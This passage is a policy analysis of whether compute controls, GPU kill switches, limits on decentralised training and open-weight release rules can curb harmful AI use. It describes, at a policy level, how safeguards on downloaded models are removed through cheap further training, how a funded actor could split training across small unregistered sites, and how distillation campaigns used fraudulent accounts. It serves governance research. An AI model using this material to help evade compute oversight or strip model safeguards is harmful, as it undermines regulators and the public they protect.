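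Puri measured how much arithmetic and memory traffic small models needed to produce text, images and speech on a V100, a data-centre GPU that NVIDIA introduced in 2017. Puri then ran many simulations with different model sizes, amounts of output and durations to get a range for each campaign. As a precaution, Puri extended every range tenfold in both directions to allow for extra work, such as background research, and for more efficient software.

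A single V100 or a single Apple M2 Ultra, a desktop chip, could handle a large part of the range of estimates for every campaign. American export controls restricted neither chip. Ten V100s could handle even the highest estimate for every campaign, and Puri found that they would cost only thousands of dollars second-hand. Together, the ten have about as much memory bandwidth as five RTX 5090 gaming cards.

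Governments could respond by lowering their limits on computing power, so Puri also estimated the computation that five ordinary uses of AI require.

| Ordinary use | Operations |
|---|---|
| Transcribing calls for 8 hours in a call centre with 20 staff | 10^13 to 10^14 |
| Screening a 1,000-person organisation's email for fraud for 8 hours | 10^14 to 10^15 |
| Recognising objects during 4 hours of self-driving | 10^16 to 10^17 |
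| Predicting the structures of 559 proteins | 10^17 to 10^18 |
| Training a system that recommends advertisements | 10^18 to 10^19 |

Puri concludes that all five needed more computation than any of the campaigns. If so, any limit low enough to stop the campaigns would also stop much ordinary business and research. According to the study, the computation used for the protein research could produce hundreds of millions of pieces of synthetic content.

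The claim about all five uses is doubtful. Puri's lowest settings for the disinformation campaign were 50,000 posts of 50 tokens each from a model with 2 billion parameters. At two operations per parameter for each token, that comes to 10^16 operations, at least ten times as many as screening the email and a hundred times as many as transcribing the calls. The highest settings come to 6 × 10^17, about the same as the protein research. Even with this correction, no threshold separates harmful uses from legitimate ones, because a limit that stopped the campaign would also stop much of the research.

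Throttling would not solve the problem either. A good gaming card can perform roughly 10^14 operations a second. If a switch cut this to 1%, the card would need about a week at best to perform the highest estimated number of operations, and the real campaign lasted two weeks.

The main limitation is that Puri did not test whether models of this size could make the campaigns succeed. Puri does cite some evidence that they could, from a study by Hackenburg and colleagues in which open models with as few as 7 billion parameters were more politically persuasive than a human control group. But a campaign needs more than computation. The email estimate, for example, assumes that the attacker has access to the company's accounts, so better account security could stop such an attack without any control over home computers.

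The alternatives Puri suggests include testing models for dangerous abilities, using AI to detect attacks, watermarking AI output and teaching the public to recognise deception. Puri finds weaknesses in all of them, and also accepts that limits on computing power can still reduce harms that grow with scale, such as mass surveillance and automated drone swarms.

### Offline devices and phone locks

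Many phones already contain a kill switch, which their owners generally welcome. Apple's Activation Lock ties an iPhone to its owner's account. If a thief erases the phone, it will not work again until it connects to Apple's servers, which will not activate it without the owner's credentials, so keeping the phone offline does not help the thief. California has required a similar function in new smartphones since 2015, but owners may turn it off.

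The anti-theft lock works because the owner wants it, sets it up and keeps the password secret, while the thief usually wants a quick sale. A kill switch for AI would have to work against the owner, who knows every password, can install other software and has years to look for a weakness.

Owners could not get around an expiring licence by keeping their machines offline. Issuing weekly licences for 3 billion PC GPUs would take about 5,000 signatures a second, which is manageable. Failed renewals would be a greater problem. If one licence in a thousand failed to arrive, 3 million GPUs would stop every week, and many of their owners would not know how to restore them. Licences would also expire on laptops that people leave unused for months or take to places with no internet connection.

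On a home computer, the GPU usually draws the screen, so stopping it could make the whole machine useless. A switch would therefore have to leave basic functions working. The owner could still run a small model on the main processor if the switch left it at full speed.

### Many makers and billions of old devices

A few designers could put a switch in nearly all data-centre chips, but the consumer market is divided among more companies. In the second quarter of 2026, Intel supplied 56% of PC GPUs, NVIDIA 23% and AMD 21%, according to Tom's Hardware's *Discrete graphics card sales hit four-year record despite soaring memory prices* (2026). Cnews.cz's *Tržní podíly GPU* (2026) notes that these figures leave out Apple computers and Chromebooks, and probably Windows laptops with Arm processors. Including phones would add Qualcomm, MediaTek, Samsung and others to the list of chip suppliers.

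NVIDIA has 90% of the market for desktop graphics cards, so a switch in those cards would mainly require one company's cooperation. But a computer with a graphics card often also has integrated graphics. PC makers installed about 118 GPUs for every 100 computers in the third quarter of 2026, according to IT之家's *JPR 数据：全球 PC GPU 出货量 2026Q3 环比下降 3.6%、同比下降 5.0%* (2026).

Makers could also restrict the software on new devices without a licence system. Aarne and Petrie cite game consoles, which make it difficult to run arbitrary programs, and suggest that a small tax on general-purpose devices could encourage more such designs. Apple could similarly remove apps that run language models from its iPhone App Store. PCs and Macs are harder to restrict because people buy them to run whatever programs they choose. Programmers and scientists would probably pay the tax.

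None of this would affect devices that people already own, which last a long time. Makers shipped about 219 million PC GPUs in the first three quarters of 2026. At that rate, shipping 3 billion would take about ten years. Desktop graphics cards turn over faster. Makers shipped 44.8 million in 2025, so replacing 183 million would take about four years. But Jon Peddie Research expects shipments to fall to 33.6 million by 2028, according to eTeknix's *Graphics Card Sales Fall 9.9% as Desktop PCs Recover Slowly* (2026). At that rate, replacing them would take more than five years.

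Some owners keep their cards for much longer. PCGamesN's *16GB VRAM now Steam's most common spec* (2026) reports that 4.5% of Steam users surveyed in July 2026 had cards with only 2 GB of memory, including models nearly ten years old. The RTX 3060, which carried the mining limiter in 2021, was still tied for the most-used card in October, according to Schroth's *November Steam Survey* (2026). It has 12 GB of memory, which is enough for Strata.

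Data centres are growing so fast that old chips soon become a small part of the total. Growth won't have this effect on consumer hardware, since Peddie expects the PC GPU market to shrink by about 3% a year until 2029. Old home computers also become more useful for AI as small models improve.

A maker could try to add a switch to existing devices through a software update, but owners could refuse the update or stay offline. NVIDIA applied its updated mining limiter to RTX 3060 cards shipped from mid-May 2021, and Gigabyte sold its versions as a new revision, according to HotHardware's *Gigabyte GeForce RTX 3060 Lite Hash Rate Cards Bring Relief*. Aarne and Petrie think recalling consumer GPUs would probably be impractical, so they expect restrictions on new GPUs to do little against malicious users, who could use old ones.

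### Why proposals leave small hardware out

Even one of the strictest proposals for controlling AI exempts ordinary home computers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns against building superhuman AI soon, calls on governments to halt dangerous advances in AI until developers can make them safely. The agreement would require the registration and monitoring of any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, or about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second.

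MIRI's *Summary* says the thresholds are meant to prevent superintelligence from being trained while leaving out most household and personal use. It estimates that an H100 has 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer PCs, so the limit of 16 H100s is equivalent to 48 to 160 PCs. At $25,000 each, 16 H100s would cost $400,000.

The agreement would also require monitoring of training runs above 10^22 FLOP and ban any above 10^24. A cluster at the size limit, running at full speed, could reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week but would need two years to reach 10^24.

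For this purpose, chips form a cluster if they are in the same place, have links between machines that total more than 25 gigabits a second, or work together over any network. In April 2026, MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* added a memory limit to make secret training across many small sites harder. A cluster would also have to register if it had more than 1,280 GB of accelerator memory, the amount in 16 H100s.

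Forty RTX 5090s have exactly that much memory. MIRI's explanation refers to "high-bandwidth memory", a type that gaming cards do not use, but the formal definition covers accelerator memory in general. Whether an internet café with 41 of these cards has to register could depend on which wording applies.

People could still run large models within the limits. A model with a trillion parameters takes 1,000 GB at 8 bits per weight, which leaves 280 GB for users' conversations and supporting software. This fits the agreement's purpose, since Scher and colleagues want to stop dangerous advances without ending access to current AI. But if a model that anyone could already download proved dangerous, the size limit would not stop people from using it on unregistered machines.

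American export rules also treat consumer GPUs as a problem mainly in large numbers. *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, explains that under the rules of about 2024, exporters needed a licence to send the most powerful gaming cards to China, but could qualify for an exception because the cards were not "designed or marketed for use in data centers".

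IAPS was concerned that Chinese organisations might stockpile high-end gaming cards, which cost less than a tenth as much as data-centre GPUs and offered three to six times the theoretical performance per dollar. It estimated that a well-funded effort could collect hundreds of thousands of cards, or even millions, over ten years. These would be enough to reproduce GPT-4 quickly, but would probably provide no more than about a fifth of the computing power that IAPS expected from China's own AI chips.

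IAPS nevertheless recommended keeping the distinction between consumer and data-centre GPUs for now, because nobody had found a technical definition that chip designers could not get around. It wanted officials to deny the exception to blacklisted buyers and to any future gaming card highly suited to large AI work. It estimated that better rules and enforcement could cut the possible stockpile by about two thirds.

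Regulating the largest developers first also has practical advantages. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) notes that rules based on very large training runs put the burden on companies that can bear it and spare users. This approach becomes less reliable as smaller systems improve. *Towards Responsible Governing AI Proliferation* (2024) warns that dangerously capable small models would undermine thresholds based on computing power and be easier to hide from officials.

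Aarne and Petrie think an international agreement could probably exempt consumer GPUs. They accept that criminals would still have small amounts of computing power, but argue that they would be unlikely to obtain the weights of powerful models if protected hardware secured them. That argument does not apply to open-weight models, and the best ones that run on gaming cards seem to be only about a year behind the frontier.

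### Privacy, ownership and the case for covering high-end cards

A kill switch that recognises AI work has to monitor what people run on machines that may also hold their medical records, photographs and private letters. Only counting operations is less intrusive, but it cannot distinguish a game from a language model. Even a licence request over the internet could reveal roughly where a device was and when someone was using it.

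Some people run models at home to protect their privacy. *Democratizing AI with Small Language Models* (2026) lists benefits of local models including control over sensitive data, lower costs and the freedom to adapt a model to an institution's needs. It also states that the same models make harmful automation easier. A kill switch would put these benefits at risk for everyone to stop a minority of users, the most determined of whom could switch to older hardware.

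Another objection is that people who buy a laptop expect to keep using it without permission, and a licence would let an authority end that use after the sale. A data-centre company can employ people to manage its licences and challenge a wrongful shutdown, but few households could. Ball argues that absolute control over all AI development is unlikely to be achievable and may not be desirable, and would focus instead on the firms that build frontier models.

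Covering only high-end cards would reduce these problems. Only 2% to 5% of the Steam machines surveyed had cards with 24 GB of memory, and NVIDIA supplies most desktop cards. Phones and ordinary laptops would stay exempt, while the people best equipped to run strong dense models would need a licence.

The boundary would soon be out of date. Suppose the memory needed for a given ability halves every year, far slower than the tenfold fall in model size that Puri found. An ability that needs a 24 GB card now would need a 12 GB card in a year and a 6 GB card in two. If a tamper-resistant switch took 18 months to 4 years to develop, as CNAS estimated for data-centre chips, cheaper cards might do the same work before the first licensed card went on sale. Owners could also divide a model between two smaller cards or use a laptop with a lot of memory.

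Aarne and Petrie considered putting a form of their guard processor in the most powerful consumer chips. They concluded that the benefits would probably not justify the administrative cost and the harm to trade and access to computing.

Measures against large clusters of gaming cards are easier to defend because they do not require anyone to monitor what people do at home. IAPS suggests that makers design consumer GPUs to differ more clearly from data-centre ones and withdraw support from customers who use them in data centres. Aarne and Petrie would discourage fast networking in consumer chips, and suggest asking distributors to prove that a random sample of their cards went to ordinary consumers. These measures would make stockpiling harder but not affect someone who runs a model on a single card.

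## Training models across many small machines

One gaming card can run a small model, but the largest training runs still use many thousands of chips in one place. Limits on large clusters depend on this concentration. If people could train strong models on machines scattered among homes or offices, officials would have no large building to look for, and switches in data-centre chips would not affect gaming cards.

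### Why ordinary training needs fast links

In ordinary training, each group of chips has its own copy of the model, and the groups combine their corrections, called gradients, after every step. A gradient contains one number for each weight, so each exchange is about as large as the model, and every group has to wait for it to finish.

Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, put typical data-centre speeds at hundreds of gigabytes a second inside a server and tens between servers. A typical home connection uploads about 60 megabits a second, or 0.0075 gigabytes a second. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that training DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion weights, at that speed would take roughly 5,000 years, because its training took about 235,000 steps and the machines would need about eight days to exchange data at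 each step.

### Training alone, then averaging

Local SGD is an older method that avoids most of these exchanges. (SGD stands for stochastic gradient descent, the standard way of adjusting weights in small steps.) Each site makes many steps on its own copy of the model before the sites average their weights. Google DeepMind's DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication", is a version for language models. One round works as follows:

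1. Every site starts with the same weights.
2. Each site trains alone on its own data for a fixed number of steps.
3. Each site calculates how far its weights have moved and sends those changes to the others.
4. The sites average the changes and apply the result to the shared weights. They also carry over part of the movement from earlier rounds, which works better than averaging alone.
5. All the sites load the new weights and start another round.

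Suppose a model has 1 billion weights and needs 100,000 training steps. At 32 bits per weight, each site would need about nine minutes to upload one set of changes to the weights at 60 megabits a second. Uploading after every step would take 20 months in total, while uploading every 500 steps would take 30 hours.

*DiLoCo* (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2023) found that eight sites could match ordinary training while communicating 500 times less. Later developers also compressed the changes to the model that sites send each other. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which each site divided its changes into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sent only the 64 largest from each block. It kept the rest and added them to the next round's changes. Each number sent took 2 bits for a rounded value and 12 for its position, so a block shrank from 131,072 bits to 896, or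 about 146-fold. The sites also exchanged changes only once every 30 steps, so the total reduction was about 4,400-fold.

Google has since removed the need for sites to wait for one another. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), a central program combines the sites' changes to the model once enough have arrived, and slow or broken sites catch up later. Google simulated 2.4 million chips that each failed about once a year. When the chips trained as one group, failures left only 40% of their capacity doing useful work. Dividing the chips into 16 independent groups raised this to 86%. Google wants these methods for its own data centres, so they will probably keep improving even if volunteers lose interest.

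### What developers have trained this way

*INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (2024) describes the first language model of 10 billion parameters trained across sites around the world, on computing power donated by companies and individuals. At most 14 sites took part at once, each with eight H100s, which are NVIDIA data-centre chips. Covenant-72B, from March 2026, is about seven times larger. Anyone could join without approval, but each site needed at least eight of NVIDIA's newer B200s. An average of 17 sites contributed to each round.

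The table compares these and two newer runs with xAI's Grok 4, which Epoch AI lists as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

| Model | Date | Parameters | Training FLOP | How many times more Grok 4 used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 2024 | 10 billion | 6 × 10^22 | 8,000 |
| Covenant-72B | March 2026 | 72 billion | 4.8 × 10^23 | 1,000 |
| Pluralis-8B | June 2026 | 8.6 billion | 3.1 × 10^22 | 16,000 |
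| Orion-100B (test) | 2026 | 100 billion | 6.6 × 10^20 | 760,000 |

The real gap is probably wider because developers no longer publish the size of most frontier runs. A forum post, *model size scaling in 2023 2031*, puts the largest models of 2026 at about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP, roughly 2,700 times as much as Covenant-72B.

Orion-100B has the most parameters in the table but had by far the least training. Cruz, in *Orion-100B*, describes the training run as a test of the system and says the company Macrocosmos stopped it after two days to save money. The run processed about 9,000 tokens a second. At that speed, the 1.1 trillion tokens Covenant-72B was trained on would have taken nearly four years.

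Covenant-72B is a usable model. It scored 67% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 66% for LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta trained in a data centre on nearly twice as much text. LLaMA-2-70B did better on several other tests. In *ImportAI 449*, Jack Clark writes that people would have been pleased with such a model in 2023 or 2024 but might find it old-fashioned in 2026. Someone who wants a capable model at home would do better to download one from a company than to help train one. Training across many small machines would matter more if companies stopped releasing model weights.

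Scattered machines are better suited to reinforcement learning, where most of the work is generating attempts at tasks. Each machine can do this alone, even with a copy of the model that is a few steps out of date. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) reports the first large run of this kind, which further trained an existing 32-billion-parameter model. According to Epoch AI, more than 800 machines took part, and those generating attempts used four times as much computing power as those updating the weights. Volunteers could therefore improve a downloaded model much more easily than train one from scratch.

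### What holds home machines back

With DiLoCo, each site must hold the whole model in memory. Training commonly takes about 16 bytes per weight, for the weight itself, its gradient and the running averages that guide each adjustment. So a gaming card with 32 GB can train a model with about 2 billion weights, although it can run one with 40 billion at 4 bits each. Software can move some of the training data held on the card, such as the running averages, to the computer's main memory, but this slows training.

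The alternative is to give each machine only a few of the model's layers. The machines must then pass results along the chain for every piece of text, and also average weights with other machines that hold the same layers. Pluralis Research used this method to train Pluralis-8B, which is the best evidence so far of what smaller machines can do. A 4,096-token text would normally produce 671 megabits of data at each handover, which would take more than three seconds to send at 200 megabits a second. Avraham and colleagues designed the model to send the same information using a hundredth of the data.

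Over 40 days, outsiders contributed 330 machines to the run, about 60 at a time. Most had gaming or workstation cards. Each needed at least 24 GB of graphics memory and 80 GB of main memory. Only 2% to 5% of the Steam machines surveyed in late 2026 had that much graphics memory. The median contributed machine had 504 GB of main memory, far more than a gaming PC, so many contributors were probably using rented or professional servers.

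Pluralis estimated that a machine might have to send and receive at least 113 megabits a second at busy times. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* cites average upload speeds for April 2026 of 57 megabits a second in the United States and 47 in China. Many homes with fast downloads would therefore upload too slowly.

Contributors' machines were unreliable in the Pluralis run, joining 669 times and leaving 607 times. The system sent work around missing machines, and when many left at once, training recovered within a few thousand steps. But Pluralis supplied 44 of the roughly 105 machines itself, including all those that ran the first and last layers. The machines running those layers provided 30% of the computing power. The run therefore does not show that volunteers could train a model without a company's support.

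Strangers may also send false results. Covenant-72B used a program that tested whether a site's changes improved the model before accepting them. Macrocosmos's first public attempt, in June 2025, failed almost immediately because of overload and deliberate attacks.

**Loss of efficiency.** Pluralis-8B processed 63% as many tokens per unit of computing power as a comparable run on H100s in one cluster. DiLoCo loses efficiency in a different way, and the loss grows with the number of sites. The sites' copies of the model drift apart as they are trained separately, and the average of several good copies can be worse than any one of them. Epoch AI reports that going from one site to eight has the same effect as losing a third of the computation. If every further eightfold increase had the same effect, training an equally good model across 10,000 sites would take about six times as much computation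 as training it in a single cluster.

### How large could a volunteer project become?

At the pace of Pluralis-8B, a run the size of Grok 4's would take almost 1,800 years. A much larger network is possible. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, reached 2.43 × 10^18 operations a second at its peak. Epoch AI calculates that a 100-day run at that rate would total about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, similar to GPT-4's. This assumes volunteers' machines could train a model as efficiently as they simulated proteins, which is doubtful because protein simulations can run separately on each machine.

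Bitcoin's network is worth about $30 billion, and the same amount spent on AI hardware could support a frontier training run. But Bitcoin miners expect to earn money, and a training network would have to offer its contributors something comparable.

Epoch AI found that the computation used in training runs over the internet had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with 5-fold for frontier runs. It still thought internet runs were unlikely to catch up this decade, because they would struggle to gather enough computing power. The runs of 2026 support that view. Covenant-72B did not exceed the range of 6 × 10^22 to 6 × 10^23 FLOP that Epoch AI gave for the largest internet runs up to December 2025.

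Volunteer projects are also easy to find, because they have to recruit strangers. Pluralis published a live dashboard, and one of its servers decided which machines could join. A regulator could order the company to stop. Under MIRI's proposed agreement, chips that work together over any network count as one cluster, so the home exemption would not cover the project as a whole. Pluralis-8B's machines together had the computing power of about 40 H100s, above the agreement's limit of 16.

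### Companies with many sites

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes these community projects from large companies that train one model across several data centres. The companies do this mainly to get enough electricity. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* proposes building smaller data centres where power is available and using them as one cluster. Each site would still draw hundreds of megawatts, so officials could find and register it. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare* reports a concern that governments would find it harder to track who owns which chips if companies abandoned giant data centres altogether.

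A funded organisation that wanted to avoid the rules could instead put data-centre chips in many small server rooms. It would avoid the volunteers' problems with weak hardware and unreliable strangers. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Robi Rahman of MIRI estimates that such a developer could exceed the training limits in existing and proposed rules using only sites too small to report, though at a steeply rising cost. The estimate is least certain for the largest runs, because the experiments behind its main efficiency figures used models of up to 16 billion parameters and no more than 16 sites.

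Rahman recommends several countermeasures. The table gives his ratings of how well four of them would work and how much they would burden everyone else.

| Countermeasure | Against private groups | Against states | Burden on others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low |
| Rewards for whistleblowers | High | Low | Very low |
| Memory limit for unregistered clusters | Medium | Medium | Low |
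| Inspections at short notice | Medium | Medium | Low |

Training across scattered machines wastes computation, so an evader needs more chips than they would in a single cluster, and officials using a registry are more likely to notice that chips are missing. If many chips stopped responding to location checks at once, that would also alert officials. A licence switch would work in small server rooms too, but limits on the links between chips are less effective against training that needs little communication. None of these hardware measures would cover older chips that lack the necessary features.

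Whistleblower rewards need no new hardware. Training across hundreds of sites requires many people to buy, install and repair the equipment, and any of them could report it. Rahman bases the idea on an American programme for securities fraud, which pays informants 10% to 30% of the resulting penalty. In 2026, the Senate passed a bill that would offer similar rewards for reporting breaches of chip export rules. A government's secret project would be much harder to expose this way, because foreign rewards and protection may not reach its staff.

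The memory limit, which MIRI has since added to its proposal, would force an evader to use more sites or accept a worse model. Rahman estimates the limit would raise the cost of a secret run of 10^25 FLOP by about half. He also suggests looking for large purchases split into small ones, as banks do to detect money laundering.

Inspectors who found one site might discover evidence of the others. The United States and Russia carried out 18 short-notice inspections a year of each other's nuclear facilities between 2011 and 2022. Rahman advises inspecting all suspected sites at the same time, because newer training methods can continue after losing a few sites. He rejects limits on home internet speeds because they would burden everyone. He also expects little from monitoring internet traffic, because most of it is encrypted and low-communication training produces little traffic.

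## Limits on releasing and copying model weights

If nobody can switch off the home computers that run downloaded models, governments and developers can only limit a model's capabilities before its release or prepare for what people do with it afterwards.

### From a data centre to a home computer

DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, the distilled model from January 2025 described earlier, took a typical route:

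1. **Training.** DeepSeek trained R1, which has 671 billion weights, on NVIDIA data-centre chips. Alibaba separately trained the much smaller Qwen2.5 32B.
2. **Distillation.** DeepSeek trained Alibaba's model further on about 800,000 examples that it had prepared with R1.
3. **Release.** DeepSeek published the weights under a licence that lets people use and change them.
4. **Download and compression.** A 100-megabit connection can download the full weights in about an hour and a half. Compressed to 4 bits each, they fit on a gaming card.
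5. **Modification.** Anyone can train the model further, remove its safeguards and publish the result under another name.

Chip controls are most effective while a developer is training a large model. DeepSeek, for example, reported using about 2,000 accelerators for nearly two months to train the model that R1 is based on.

Distilling a small model takes far less computation. Training requires about six operations per weight for each token. If the 800,000 examples averaged 5,000 tokens, one pass through them would take about 8 × 10^20 FLOP, or a little more than a day on one server with eight H100s at full speed. Chinese universities have obtained that many chips despite export controls.

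Chip controls matter more for large-scale distillation, such as training a model with hundreds of billions of weights on many millions of answers. Khaleej Times' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) notes that distillation cannot reproduce all of a leading model's abilities or remove the need for advanced computing power.

After the first public download of a model's weights, a kill switch in data-centre chips has no effect on copies that run on consumer hardware. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes release as a one-way decision, because a developer can open a closed model later but cannot take back weights that are already public.

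### Testing before release

Testing limits releases only if the developer is willing to delay or cancel them. Models with downloadable weights also need more extensive testing than hosted models, because users with the weights can remove the safeguards that make a model refuse dangerous requests. Tse and colleagues, from the Chinese AI safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), recommend that testers remove these safeguards, train the model for dangerous tasks and measure what it can do. Testers should compare the result with what people can already do using existing tools, since a model that adds little to those tools also adds little risk.

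A few months before the framework appeared, on 14 August 2026, Z.ai announced that it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Selected security partners got access first. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on a benchmark for finding known flaws, higher than Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A Concordia AI researcher quoted in eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* knew of no earlier case of a Chinese lab publicly justifying such a delay on safety grounds.

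noze's *GLM-5.3* reports that Z.ai published the weights on 25 August, three days early, which cut the delay to eleven days. That may be enough time to find some faults in a model, but not to repair much of the software it could attack. In September, when the weights could no longer be withdrawn, an American developer reported that Z.ai's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) describes this finding in a joint report with the House select committee on China.

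Government testing has also been late. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, finished assessing GLM-5.2, the previous version, 22 days after its release. It found that the model's safeguards let it help develop cyberattacks.

The American system for reviewing models before release leaves out open-weight models. An executive order signed in June 2026 lets the government examine certain models up to 30 days before release. According to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), the framework that officials presented in August covers only closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities, and developers submit them voluntarily. The review therefore omits open-weight models, which a company cannot withdraw after release as it could a closed model. *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that officials told companies they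 were considering extending the framework to open-weight models.

Tse and colleagues note that the code of practice under the EU's AI Act requires testing and incident reports for open-weight models that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) criticises this threshold for ignoring what happens after training. A model with 27 billion weights would reach the threshold only after training on about 60 trillion tokens, so many models for home computers probably fall below it.

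A developer also can't test every later version of a model. GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, and all its gains came from further training. Z.ai's model page, *GLM-5.3*, says the model's hacking ability developed faster than the company expected. Tse and colleagues want developers to repeat the relevant tests after any major change, but an outsider who further trains a downloaded model has no such duty to the original developer.

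### Filtering the training data

A safeguard added after training is meant to suppress something the model has learned. Filtering removes dangerous material, such as technical texts about biological weapons, from the training data before training starts. Only the developer who trains the original model can filter its data, and others can undermine this by releasing a comparable model trained on unfiltered data.

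Tse and colleagues consider filtering training data one of the most durable defences. In the studies they cite, filtered models resisted later harmful training much better than models with safeguards added afterwards, and did no worse on unrelated tasks. But a user can supply the missing facts in a document or let the model search for them. Researchers also don't know exactly which material produces which ability.

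*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, October 2026) weakens the case further. The researchers found that a filtered model's apparent resistance to tampering could disappear when they expressed its weights in a different but equivalent form. They tested one pair of models on questions about biology, so the finding may not apply to every filter. It does mean that a developer cannot treat the absence of dangerous material as proof that a model will be slow to learn it.

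Filtering training data is also a poor way to keep a model from learning to hack. Anthropic did not train Mythos Preview on security tasks, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. The model's hacking skills came from training in coding, reasoning and working independently. A developer who removed everything that contributes to hacking would probably also remove much of what makes the model a good programmer.

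### Safeguards that survive modification

Developers normally train a finished model to refuse harmful requests. Tse and colleagues report that a small amount of further training can remove this safeguard, and that even ordinary training for a harmless purpose can accidentally weaken it. The House Homeland Security Committee estimates that removing the safeguards from Z.ai's model costs a few thousand dollars of computing. Once one team has paid for this and shared the altered version, everyone else can download it.

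Tamper-resistant training aims to make removing a model's safeguards nearly as expensive as training a new model. Tse and colleagues find that current methods often fail when someone deliberately tries to undo them. A related technique, unlearning, tries to erase particular knowledge from a trained model but often only hides it. Even when the knowledge is erased, a capable model may be able to use it again if the user includes it in a prompt. Tests of these methods can make them look stronger than they are.

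Some researchers propose encrypting the weights so that a GPU can run or change the model only after an authorised decryption step. This resembles a licence switch, but it locks one model instead of the whole chip. Nobody has demonstrated it on a frontier model. It would need new security features in consumer GPUs, and a single leak of the decrypted weights would defeat it.

### Action by hosting sites

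Most people find open-weight models on sites such as Hugging Face, GitHub and the Chinese site ModelScope. These sites could verify the identity of people who download the most dangerous models, and remove versions whose makers have stripped out the safeguards. Tse and colleagues regard these sites as the natural place to control access once the developer no longer controls it.

The sites would have to cooperate across borders, since a user refused by one site can try another. They would also have to recognise altered copies. People often upload modified versions of a model without the restrictions in its original licence, and the House Homeland Security Committee warns that companies can rename a model and build it into other products without disclosing its origin. Developers can put a hidden mark in the weights to help trace copies, but a skilled person can defeat it. Removing a model from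 the main sites would make it harder for casual users to find, but would hardly affect people who already have the file and can pass it on directly.

American officials have focused on businesses and public bodies. The House report recommends banning Chinese models from federal systems and high-risk critical infrastructure, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. The administration has considered making companies disclose their use of Chinese models, as Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* reports. Neither measure would affect a private person running a model at home.

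### Limits on distillation

Distilling a hosted model requires only its answers, so to prevent it, the developer has to identify which customers are collecting answers for training. In February 2026, Anthropic disclosed that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude, according to Just Security. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which an ordinary business could easily reach. To detect such a campaign, a developer has to find links between accounts that look harmless individually.

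On 8 September, the NSA, the FBI and the American cybersecurity agency CISA accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai) of "industrial-scale" distillation. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* reports that the companies allegedly obtained billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok through millions of requests. They allegedly used intermediaries and misused accounts to get around the developers' controls. The agencies described distillation itself as a legitimate technique.

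Sources disagree on how much these companies depend on distillation. According to CyberScoop, the agencies wrote that the campaigns "form the core—not merely a supplement—of their AI development strategy". Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that distillation was only one factor, alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. American developers can count suspicious requests, but they cannot tell from those counts how much of a finished model's ability came from the answers.

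Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that sanctions were possible, but by late November the United States had not punished any of the six companies for distillation. One of them, Z.ai, was however on the Commerce Department's Entity List, a trade blacklist. At talks in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as standard practice and made no firm commitments.

Developers have done more themselves. In October, Anthropic stopped users from altering conversation records in ways that helped them extract the model's reasoning, and separated its older and newer models more strictly, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026). How well these measures work is still unclear.

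Such measures should work better against large campaigns than small ones, because a few thousand requests would be very hard to distinguish from normal use. Khaleej Times describes a 2024 project in which Shanghai researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them and used them to make 10,750 examples for training a model with 72 billion weights.

Limits on hosted models also can't stop people from distilling large models whose weights are already public. Anyone with R1's weights and enough hardware can distil it without an account. Stricter controls at American companies might still slow the next large Chinese model and delay the small models distilled from it.

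### Using the delay to prepare

Open-weight models reach a given ability some months after the best closed ones, and models that can run on gaming graphics cards take longer still. Governments and companies can use this delay to make the ability less dangerous.

Project Glasswing is the clearest attempt so far. When Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April 2026, it gave the model to large technology companies, the Linux Foundation and more than 40 other organisations so they could find and fix flaws in their software before similar models became widely available. Epoch AI found that Mythos Preview was a major advance in building working attacks from known flaws, so there was good reason to expect trouble.

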